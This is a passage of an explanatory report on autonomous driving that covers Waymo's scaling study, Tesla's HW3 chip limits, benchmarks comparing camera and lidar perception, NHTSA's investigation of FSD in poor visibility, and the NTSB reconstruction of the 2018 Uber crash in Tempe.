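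The Waymo team used 59.8 million 30-second recordings of driving, all done by human staff. That is about 500,000 hours, though the team's table gives 447,000. The team trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The largest training budget was more than 100 times the smallest.

They measured error with a quantity called cross-entropy loss. If a model gave probability p to the movement that a road user actually made, the loss for that step is −ln p. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The simplest scaling law relates the average loss L to the training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

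L = aC^(−b),

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. Suppose b is 0.1. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Another tenfold increase cuts what remains by 21% again. Halving the loss takes about 1,000 times as much compute.

The losses in Waymo's study bent away from this curve, and the team got a better fit by adding a constant, a floor that more compute can't reduce. With invented numbers, a floor of 0.6 changes the picture considerably:

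| Training compute | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The study also estimated how best to use more training compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. This need for data supports Tesla's argument for a large fleet.

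Driving models can also learn from other road users. Models trained without the Waymo car's own path could still predict that path from what they had learned about others on the road. Ten miles of data on other road users were as useful for training as two to three miles of the Waymo car's own driving.

Predicting what happens in a recording is easier than driving, because a wrong prediction doesn't change what happens next. In a closed-loop simulation, the model's choices move the car, and small errors can build up. The team gave each model some extra training to plan a path along a set route, then ran it in 30-second simulations, with the model choosing an action ten times a second. They tuned the models to be about equally assertive. A run failed if the car collided or progressed much more or much less than the human driver had.

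The number of failed runs fell as training compute rose. This is stronger evidence for the third view than Tesla's takeover counts, because the team kept the model's design and the tests the same while changing the scale. But a run counts as one failure whether the car was too timid or hit someone, and the simulator only imitates traffic. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their compute budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a power law for closed-loop driving. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes a stronger prediction, that developers will begin to know "with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will improve performance.

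### What the models received as input

These models received each road user's position, heading, speed and size, together with the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights. Waymo's perception software had already worked all of this out, so none of the models processed images or lidar points. The study doesn't name any sensors, but its data came from Waymo's own cars, which carry lidar.

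The study therefore shows what learning adds once a car has a good description of the scene. It can't show how much worse a car would drive with cameras alone, because every model in the main comparison received the same kind of description. Lidar could be essential, or cameras could supply an equally good description, and the results would fit either case equally well.

Two of the results suggest that perception still matters. The models predicted the Waymo car's own path better than those of other vehicles, which Baniodeh and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of perception noise in the car's recorded position. They also suspect that the floor in their scaling law exists partly because the models received so little information about the scene. For example, a box around a pedestrian doesn't show which way the person is looking. Camera images could supply that detail, so using the cameras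 better might lower the floor without adding lidar.

Other teams have included perception, on a smaller scale. In *ML Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, Yao, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) at the self-driving company Nuro fitted similar curves for behaviour and tested a perception model at several sizes. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zheng and co-workers, who trained end-to-end models on 30,000 hours of driving. Performance improved as a power law with the amount of data, and adding examples of rare situations helped a great deal. They also describe a model built by Hu and co-workers at Wayve that generates driving video. Larger versions trained on 4,700 hours of driving produced better video, which is only indirect evidence that they would drive better.

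Wayve builds its system around the model and lets the sensors vary from one carmaker to the next. Its software has driven cars with only cameras, cars with cameras and radar, and a prototype that Nissan demonstrated in 2025 with 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar. If one model can adapt to all of these cars, much of what it has learned about driving can't depend on a particular sensor. But Nissan thought a lidar was worth including. Wayve could test how much it adds by training the same model with and without the lidar data and comparing the two versions in the same situations.

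### The computer in the car

A model can be good enough to drive and still be too large for the car's computer. Tesla's older computer, HW3, has about an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4, instead of the third that Tesla intended, because of what looks like a hardware bug in its chip. Musk discussed the fault at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Electrek report, he blamed a design from another company in the chip's network controller. He did not name the supplier or explain when Tesla found the problem, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026).

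Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. A large network's parameters don't fit inside the processor, so the chip has to read them from memory each time it runs the network. In 2019 Tesla gave HW3's bandwidth as 68 gigabytes per second. AI4 has 224, and an eighth of that is 28, about 40% of the figure Tesla gave for HW3.

To see what this costs, suppose a network must run 20 times a second and each parameter takes up one byte. The largest network that the chip could read in full each time would be:

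| Chip | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| HW3 with the bug | 28 | 1.4 billion parameters |
| HW3 as Tesla described it | 68 | 3.4 billion parameters |
| AI4 | 224 | 11.2 billion parameters |

Real limits are lower, because images and intermediate results also use bandwidth. On these figures, the bug more than halved the size of the model HW3 might have run. But even without the bug, HW3 would have fallen far short of AI4. Musk also found the cameras inadequate, a problem unrelated to the bug.

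Tesla's workaround is distillation, which Waymo also uses to fit its models into cars. Electrek (2026) reports that HW3 cars were stuck on version 12.6 for more than a year before Tesla compressed its newer model into "v14 Lite", which it released widely in July 2026. Some owners then reported overheating, and a few reported computer failures. Lambert (2026) reports in *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* that, in August, an owner said the new version had driven over a log at 32 mph. The incident alone can't show whether the camera images were too coarse, the compressed model was too weak, or the full model would have made the same mistake.

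HW3 is a problem for the third view because Tesla had promised buyers something very like it, that their cars needed only better software to drive themselves, and for HW3 the promise was wrong. Electrek (2026) notes that the company charged up to $15,000 for that software. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports that Musk has now raised the possibility of a discount on a new car for those who paid.

AI4 may also reach its limit. Tesla plans a version with 64 GB of memory instead of 32, which Electrek (2026) takes as a sign that memory is already tight. But Tesla's driverless cars in Austin run on AI4, so the upgrade doesn't show that the present chip is inadequate. Musk expects the next chip, AI5, to be 40 times better "by some metrics", according to Tom's Hardware. In October Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027, but Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most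 important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company skipped a question about upgrading HW3.

Waymo's scaling study suggests that better driving does not always require a much larger computer. Its best models were small, and a smaller model could compete with a larger one by generating more possible futures and grouping similar ones. Beyond a certain point, the larger model made better use of the computing power. These models also started from a compact description of the scene, whereas a Tesla has to process video from eight cameras.

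### Maps, remote staff and the decision to release

Perhaps neither sensors nor models were decisive. A company can make a service more reliable by choosing where and when its cars drive. Suppose a car fails 10 times in 100,000 miles, and nine of those failures happen in 10,000 difficult miles, such as storms and a few awkward junctions. If the company avoids those miles, the failure rate drops from one per 10,000 miles to one per 90,000, with the same sensors and model. Tesla's early closing time in Austin is one such restriction.

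Waymo says detailed maps give its validation a head start in new areas, so it can offer driverless rides there from the first trip. Remote staff can also help by rescuing stopped cars. Musk said at the December meeting that Cybercabs get stuck and that employees drive them remotely, according to AIAIAI.FYI. But remote employees usually can't react quickly enough to prevent a crash, so remote help better explains how a service keeps running than how it avoids collisions.

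Testing and caution also affect when a service opens. Waymo says it tests its software over tens of billions of simulated miles and combines the measurements with expert judgement before a release. Extra checks make sense because, as Thirumalai told Axios, even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and a car on the road has no refresh button.

The date of a company's first driverless ride is a poor measure of its technology, because each company decides how much risk to accept, and a cautious one might wait another year with the same car. But maps and remote help can't explain the long delay before driverless services any better than sensors can. DARPA gave the 2007 finalists a digital map, and Boss's designers suggested remote help in 2008, yet Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the general public until 2020.

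Testing is a stronger candidate because it improved a great deal over those years, but it is hard to separate from learning. Waymo now uses learned models to simulate traffic and to find bad driving in its recordings, so progress in AI has improved its testing as well as its cars' driving.

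## How closely cameras can match lidar in measuring the scene

Researchers use public recordings from cars with both sensors to test whether cameras can supply as good a description of the scene as lidar. Waymo's scaling study couldn't test this because it gave every model a finished description. Networks can now use images alone to recover much of what lidar measures, but lidar detectors still find more objects and locate them more accurately. In planning tests, where a network only has to choose a good path, camera-only systems score almost as high as those with lidar.

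### How researchers score detection

A 3D object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Precision is the share of its boxes that match real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Reporting more boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision.

Average precision (AP) combines the two. Suppose a scene has four cars and a network reports five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when the network finds the first car, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The fourth car, which it never finds, counts as 0. The simplest form of AP is the average of these four values, 2.75/4, or about 69%.

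One of the main datasets, nuScenes, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a 32-laser lidar. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that a predicted box counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the real object's centre, measured along the ground. The benchmark calculates average precision (AP) with distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, then averages over these limits and ten object classes to get mean average precision (mAP). A camera network that recognises a car but places it 3 m too far away gets credit only at the 4 m limit.

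The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives mAP half the weight:

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, e))]/10.

The sum covers five average errors e, in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked.

### Turning images into lidar points

In 2018 image-based detectors were far less accurate than lidar-based ones, and researchers commonly blamed poor depth estimates. *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation* (Wang, Chao et al., 2018) argued that the bigger problem was how networks represented depth. Earlier systems attached a depth to each pixel and processed the result as an image. But at the edge of a car, one pixel may belong to the car and the next to a building 30 m behind it, and the network blends the two. Distant cars also appear smaller in the image, which makes them harder to detect.

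Pseudo-lidar has three steps. First, a network estimates the depth of every pixel from a pair of stereo images. Simple geometry then turns each pixel and its depth into a point in space, producing a cloud of points like a lidar's. Finally, a detector designed for lidar and retrained on these points finds the objects. One of the two detectors tested uses a view from above, where points that appear next to each other are also close together in the scene and a car is the same size at any distance.

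The test used KITTI, an older dataset that matches predicted boxes to true ones by overlap. For cars, the usual rule requires the space the two boxes share to be at least 70% of the space they cover together. A perfectly sized box for a car 4.5 m long fails if it is 80 cm too far forward.

| KITTI test | Best earlier image-based system | Pseudo-lidar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cars, position from above | 22.0% | 74.0% | 89.4% |
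| Moderately hard cars, full 3D box | 9.8% | 37.9% | 73.5% |
| Moderately hard pedestrians, full 3D box | none reported | 19.4% | 56.5% |

The easy cars are generally those within 30 m. The jump from 22% to 74% slightly overstates the effect of the method, because the 22% system used one camera and the 74% system used a stereo pair. The best pseudo-lidar system with one camera scored 40.6%.

Wang and colleagues ran one detector on the same depth estimates in two formats. For moderately hard cars, it scored 11.9% when the depths were stored as an image and 54.7% when they were converted to points seen from above. Only the format changed, so the gain came entirely from how the software used the depth estimates.

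The remaining gap was widest for small and distant objects, partly because stereo depth errors grow with the square of distance. The images also had only 0.4 megapixels, so a distant car covered just a few pixels. The follow-up *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (2019) called faraway objects the method's main weakness and improved detection of them by 40%. Its combined approach corrected the cameras' depth estimates with direct distance measurements from a cheap lidar with very few beams.

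### Bird's-eye views and occupancy

Later networks learned to build the view from above without first converting every pixel to a point. Much like Tesla's network, *BEVFormer* (2022) merges features from every camera and from earlier moments into a grid covering the ground around the car. A detector then finds objects in the grid.

BEVFormer, a camera system, achieved a nuScenes detection score (NDS) of 56.9, which was 9 points higher than earlier camera systems. The BEVFormer paper described this as on par with lidar baselines, but those baselines were older lidar systems. TransFusion, a lidar detector published the same month, scored 70.1 on a different set of nuScenes scenes, according to Papers With Code 2's *3D on nuScenes LiDAR only*.

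Occupancy networks, such as Tesla's, extend the grid upwards into voxels. In *Occ3D*'s (2023) version of the task, the network marks each voxel as free, occupied or unobserved, and identifies what fills the occupied ones. The "unobserved" label matters because a planner should not treat the space behind a parked van as empty when it may hide a pedestrian. *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites numerous studies that found occupancy prediction has advantages over detecting objects as boxes. A box around a crane, for example, would include a lot of empty air beneath its arm.

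### Current detection scores

In recent nuScenes results, lidar still outperforms cameras, and combining the two works better than lidar alone. *CAM3DNet* (2026) reports a strong, though not record, camera-only result. The combined system in the table is MV2DFusion, with scores from a comparison in *MambaFusion* (2026).

| System | Sensors | nuScenes scenes | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM3DNet (April 2026) | Cameras | Test | 57.1 | 64.1 |
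| LION (July 2024) | Lidar | Validation | not listed | 72.1 |
| MV2DFusion (listed February 2026) | Cameras and lidar | Test | 74.5 | 76.7 |

The MambaFusion paper reports a higher total for its own system, 77.2 NDS, but the component scores it lists give only about 76 under the NDS formula.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) compare camera, lidar and combined systems on the same validation scenes. Their camera detector scored 55.0 mAP, more than 10 points below the 65.5 scored by their lidar detector, the lidar-only version of TransFusion. Adding cameras to TransFusion raised its score by 2 points to 67.5, and the best combined system they tested reached 72.1.

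The nuScenes lidar is also coarse by current standards, with half as many lasers as the Velodyne from the 2007 race. If its beams spread over 40 degrees, neighbouring ones are about 68 cm apart at 30 m, roughly the height of a traffic cone. A denser lidar might outperform cameras by more, especially on small objects, although the nuScenes cameras are also much less sharp than Waymo's newest ones.

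### Where cameras and lidar disagree

An overall score doesn't show whether two sensors miss the same objects. Cao and colleagues ran the camera detector and the lidar detector separately on the same scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects.

| Object | Found by camera alone | Found by lidar alone |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 16.8% | 14.3% |
| Bicycle | 14.2% | 18.5% |
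| Pedestrian | 13.7% | 20.8% |
| Car | 5.3% | 19.6% |
| Truck | 2.9% | 24.2% |
| All objects | 8.6% | 22.4% |

The camera alone detected cones nearly six times as often as trucks. A cone may fall between lidar beams, while a truck is large enough to return many points even when far away. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 m, where the lidar points had thinned out but the images were still sharp enough to show small objects. In KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of Waymo's recordings, pedestrians were also more likely than cars to be detected only by the camera.

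In these counts, the camera and lidar detectors missed the same objects more often than they would have if they failed independently. The camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about 21%, but both missed 31%. Distance probably explains much of the overlap, since both missed 58% of objects beyond 50 m. The miss rates are less alarming than they sound because they count each object in each labelled frame, including ones far away or mostly hidden. A moving car gets many more chances to detect an object as it approaches.

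The results also depend on the software. Using camera images alone, an older, weaker network found only 6.4% of pedestrians, while the newest found 13.7%. Both networks used images from the same cameras, so some of the older network's shortfall came from the model rather than the cameras. Lidar also had a bigger advantage behind the car than in front. Cao and colleagues think this may be because the rear camera's wider lens captures less detail.

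They used these patterns to map how reliable each sensor is at each place around the car, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points. They added a small layer to four existing fusion systems so that each could give more weight to the more reliable sensor. TransFusion gained 1.3 mAP. BEVFusion gained 1.1, but extra training without the map accounted for 0.3 of that, and a random map made it slightly worse. GAFusion, the best of the four, gained just 0.1, probably because it had already learned most of these patterns.

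Engineers can look up the reliability the map assigns to any location, which partly answers the complaint that they can't check how a learned system weighs its sensors. But the map covers only missed objects, not false alarms. It also leaves out light and weather, so it can't be used to judge how reliable a car's cameras are in fog, the condition that matters most to the argument over conflicting sensors.

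### From detecting objects to planning a path

In detection scores, a parked car 45 m behind the vehicle counts about as much as one stopped directly ahead, although only the car ahead is likely to affect the driving. Planning benchmarks are meant to measure the driving itself.

In NAVSIM, a widely used one, a network receives real sensor data and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path. In the first version, other road users don't react to it. Wozniak, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PRIX*, give the formula for the resulting score, called PDMS:

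PDMS = NC × DAC × (weighted average of EP, TTC and C).

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC the time left before a possible collision, and C comfort. Because NC and DAC multiply the other terms, a path that leaves the drivable area scores zero however smooth it is.

PRIX is a camera-only planner that uses only the current images and the car's speed, acceleration and route command. One network extracts details from the images and adjusts them using context from the whole scene. Another starts with rough versions of common paths and refines them in two steps. The model has 37 million parameters and runs 57 times a second on a desktop graphics card. The comparison below also includes MOJITO, which Cheng, Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026 and tested with and without lidar.

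| Planner | Sensors | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network given only the car's own state | None | 65.6 |
| Transfuser | Cameras and lidar | 84.0 |
| MOJITO, camera-only version | Cameras | 86.8 |
| PRIX | Cameras | 87.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 88.1 |
| MOJITO, full version | Cameras and lidar | 88.9 |

PRIX almost matched DiffusionDrive, from which it took its planning method, and beat several systems that had lidar. A camera-only car can therefore score well on this benchmark despite the gap in detection. A planner doesn't need to locate every object to within half a metre, and the right path depends largely on the road's layout, which cameras capture well.

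The two versions of MOJITO offer a closer test of lidar, because the same team built both. Lidar added 2.1 points, about a tenth of the 21-point gap between the camera-only version and the network with no sensors. However, PDMS understates the importance of rare failures. The drivable-area score rose from 95.3 to 96.9, which cut the shortfall from a perfect score by about a third, and the shortfall in avoiding collisions fell by 30%. Reductions of that size matter a great deal to a company trying to remove its last failures.

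Lidar helped only when the software used it well. When Cheng and colleagues grouped the lidar points with a method designed for single objects, the score fell to 86.1, below the score for cameras alone. They recovered the benefit by sorting the points into a fixed grid that kept their true distances from the car. These results support both Musk's claim that adding a sensor can make a system worse and the reply that better fusion can solve the problem.

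Scores from different papers are harder to compare. On NAVSIM's stricter second version, MOJITO reports 88.4 and PRIX 84.2, against 90.3 for the human driving. None of the nine component scores differs by more than 0.6, so the 4.2-point difference between the two totals may come from how the teams calculated them rather than from lidar.

### Waymo's camera-only model

EMMA, the research model that Dolgov judged far short of what a driverless service needs, is Waymo's own test of cameras alone. Hwang, Xu and colleagues built it from Google's Gemini (*EMMA*, 2024). The model takes camera images, a route command and the car's recent positions, and outputs text. It gives a path as a list of coordinates and a detected car as a line of numbers for its position, size and heading.

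"EMMA: End-to-End Multimodal Model for Autonomous Driving" compares EMMA, which uses cameras, with two earlier Waymo planning models whose inputs, such as the positions of road users, came largely from lidar. When all the models trained on the same public data, EMMA's predicted position five seconds ahead was off by 0.68 m on average, compared with 0.70 m and 0.63 m for the others. EMMA's error fell to 0.54 m after it also trained on about 203,000 hours of Waymo's private driving data and learned to write out its reasoning before predicting. The older models didn't get the extra data, so the comparison can't show how much of EMMA's advantage came from its training and how much from the sensors.

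On the Waymo Open Dataset, EMMA detected vehicles with 16.3% higher precision than BEVFormer at the same recall. The test uses "longitudinal error tolerant" matching, which allows some error in distance along the line of sight. This is sensible for comparing cameras with each other, but because it permits errors that lidar would prevent, the scores don't show how close EMMA comes to lidar.

Hwang and colleagues list several limits:

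- The model processes at most four frames, too few to remember what happened earlier in a drive.
- It can't use lidar or radar, because the models it builds on learned from images and text. The team thinks a good lidar encoder would need large-scale training on data aligned with camera images.
- Its descriptions of the scene usually agree with the path it chooses, but nothing guarantees that they will.
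- A version optimised for speed runs three times a second, so a car at 15 m/s would travel 5 m between updates.

In one failure shown in the EMMA paper, the model missed a distant oncoming vehicle for one frame while planning to move left, then detected it in the next. A lidar might have caught it sooner, but sharper cameras might also have helped, because EMMA used lower-resolution images than some of its competitors.

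### Lidar in the training data

"Camera-only" describes the sensors on the car, but lidar often helps train the network. Wang and colleagues' best depth network learned from lidar points projected onto the images. Its full-box score for moderately hard cars was 37.9%, compared with 27.4% for a version trained on a standard set of 200 images. Some of that gain came from having many more images, but lidar made it possible to label them all with depths.

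PRIX also depended heavily on labels. Trained only to copy human paths, it scored 70.4, less than 5 points above the network with no sensors. Training it to also detect road users and map the road raised the score to 87.8. The labels come from a dataset recorded by cars with lidar, so lidar probably helped to train PRIX even though PRIX never receives lidar data. MOJITO's camera-only version, which learned from paths without such labels, scored one point less than PRIX. That difference is about half of what MOJITO gained from lidar, so better labels may replace some of the benefit of the sensor, although the two models differ in other ways.

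Lidar also affects how camera networks are scored. According to *Mono3DV* (2026), the Waymo Open Dataset sets an object's difficulty by how many lidar points fall within its box. A dark car that returns few points can therefore count as hard even if it is obvious in the image. If annotators rely on lidar and overlook an object it missed, a camera network's correct detection of that object may be scored as a false alarm, which would make cameras look worse than they are.

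Some teams avoid lidar depth labels. *FCOS3D-MVDet3D*, an entry on Waymo's camera leaderboard by Wang, Lian and colleagues, used none in training or operation. The network still learned from the dataset's 3D boxes, which annotators place with the help of lidar.

A network learns from lidar labels how to interpret the clues in its images, but the labels can't supply information the images lack, such as the outline of an unlit pedestrian against a black background.

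### What the scores leave out

The benchmarks cover only part of what a car must detect. The nuScenes score counts ten classes of object, so a network gets no credit for detecting a mattress in the road. The score also excludes vehicles beyond 50 m, pedestrians beyond 40 m and cones beyond 30 m. A car at 30 m/s (about 67 mph) needs roughly 64 m to stop under hard braking, not counting reaction time. The benchmark therefore leaves out the distances that matter most on a motorway, which are also the distances at which stereo cameras are least accurate.

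A single score can also hide poor performance at night. If a tenth of the objects appear in the dark and a network finds those half as often as the others, its overall recall is only 5% lower than it would be in daylight alone. *UniDA3D* (2026) addresses the shortage of difficult scenes by turning ordinary nuScenes images into artificial night, haze and rain. *SARFusion* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a system trains on normal scenes and is then tested on degraded ones without further training. Artificial haze can test how well a network handles a faint image, but it may not reproduce how real fog scatters light.

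Dataset teams calibrate their sensors carefully, but vibration and heat can gradually shift the sensors on a working car. *MambaFusion* cites drifts of 0.5 to 2 degrees. At 50 m, a one-degree error shifts an object's apparent position sideways by 87 cm. When the team turned the cameras by one degree and shifted them by 10 cm, a version of its system lost 5.3 points of NDS, or 3.2 with a component that learns to realign the data. Camera-only systems can have this problem too. PRIX learns the fixed layout of its cameras during training, and Wozniak and colleagues say it would need retraining for a different layout. They also list bad weather, hidden objects and failed or badly calibrated cameras as weaknesses.

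Another flaw in planning tests is that many recorded scenes require almost no decisions. On the nuScenes planning test, a network that receives only the car's own motion has an average error of 0.35 m, close to EMMA's 0.32 m. UniAD, an influential camera-based system, has an error of 0.66 m in the same comparison. Keeping the same speed and direction is often enough to stay near the human driver's path, so a low error can be poor evidence of what a system detected.

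Scores drop sharply in harder scenes. On NAVSIM's navhard test, which adds artificial continuations of difficult situations, camera-only MOJITO scored 29.0, ahead of the rivals Cheng and colleagues list. The test provides no lidar data for those continuations, so it can't measure how much lidar would help in the situations where a car might need it most.

Even a perfect score on nuScenes would not rule out the rarest errors, because its 150 validation scenes add up to 50 minutes of driving, or 25 miles at an average of 30 mph. A fault that causes a crash once in a million miles would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of appearing in those 25 miles.

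## Whether crashes come from failing to see or failing to understand

Crash investigations can reveal rare faults that 50 minutes of recorded driving would almost certainly miss. They also help show whether a car failed to detect an object or detected it but misjudged what it was or what it would do. A better sensor may help with the first kind of failure but usually won't help with the second. Cars have also made bad decisions after a collision had already begun.

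### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area with poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, the Tesla killed a pedestrian.

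On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and planned to examine six more recent incidents. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). That is the number of Teslas equipped with FSD, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

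NHTSA also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024 it was concerned that FSD did not react appropriately to poor visibility. The 2026 analysis focuses on the "degradation detection system", software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software in 2021 as it began to drop radar. Because FSD is a driver-assistance product, Tesla can rely on the driver when the cameras fail, but only if the driver finds out in time.

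Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 30 m/s (about 67 mph) when a cloud of dust hides a stopped vehicle 100 m ahead. Hard braking takes about 64 m, which leaves 36 m, or 1.2 seconds, for the software to notice the problem and the driver to respond. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla how long each step takes, from the dust coming into view to the alert and the handover.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA found that in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Only better sensing could have revealed a vehicle that the cameras never captured, but better software might have kept track of one that FSD detected and then lost in the glare.

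### Why software can miss its own blindness

A network can report no objects either because the road is empty or because glare hides it. The software therefore needs other clues to tell the two apart, such as a loss of contrast or lane markings that disappear closer to the car than usual. It also needs a threshold for when those clues justify an alert.

Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving. With invented detection rates, two possible thresholds might give these results:

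| Threshold | Dangerous minutes detected | Dangerous minutes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 999 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 |

With the low threshold, about ten of every eleven alerts are false, and drivers may learn to ignore them. The high threshold is less annoying but misses 20 times as many dangerous minutes.

NHTSA suspects that Tesla faced such a choice. The agency asked Tesla for the system's thresholds and error counts, and about any changes since April 2023 that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Fewer false alarms could make drivers take the remaining alerts more seriously, but a silent yellow alert is easier to miss.

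The investigation excludes some conditions that are hard for cameras. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as a condition the car can't clear, and notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. The nine crashes therefore provide little evidence of how well Tesla's cameras detect a pedestrian on an unlit road.

### Tesla's software fixes

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily that it would have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

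Elon Musk has described a different improvement, to the camera data. When an analyst asked about glare, fog and dust in April 2025, Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. He said Tesla uses "direct photon count", which bypasses the image signal processor that normally turns a camera's raw readings into a picture. He also claimed that the cars can see slightly better in fog than the average person.

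Bypassing the processor could plausibly help with glare. A sensor that records 12 bits per pixel distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness, while an ordinary 8-bit image has only 256, so the raw readings may preserve a faint outline beside the sun that the picture loses. But once a pixel reaches its maximum reading, software can't tell how much more light arrived. Raw data also can't restore light that fog or dust scattered before it reached the lens. Musk gave no measurements, so NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results and to assess whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

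NHTSA has also requested tests and internal messages related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it says appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) concludes that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. The title makes that plausible, but Electrek had not read the document. Even if Electrek is right, radar that helped an older version of the software might add less to a newer one.

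Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA's 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about the radar document, photon counting and the individual crashes. The investigation was still open on 6 August, when NHTSA granted the extension. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027 in this case.

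### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had a lidar on its roof, eight radars and ten cameras, although four close-range cameras were not in use. It reported no sensor faults and detected her more than five seconds before the impact.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did with that detection. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*:

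| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
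| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It gave no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road.

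At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved about 3.6 m sideways, nearly the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. The software could have detected that movement without identifying her as a pedestrian or a cyclist if it had kept her earlier positions when it changed her label.

The system also could not classify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk as someone with a destination. It could predict that person's path from their measured speed, but only while it kept labeling them a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label in the timeline above. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

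The car had enough time to stop. It was travelling at about 45 mph, and its software could brake at up to 7 m/s², building up to that limit over 1.4 seconds. Stopping would have taken about 42 m, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed, so it needed to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact. The lidar had detected her three seconds before then.

The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, as designed. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the human operator took over if necessary. If the car could no longer avoid the crash when the delay ended, the system was designed to give a warning and slow the car gradually, but not to brake fully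 just to make the impact less severe.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began steering 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and had earlier cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

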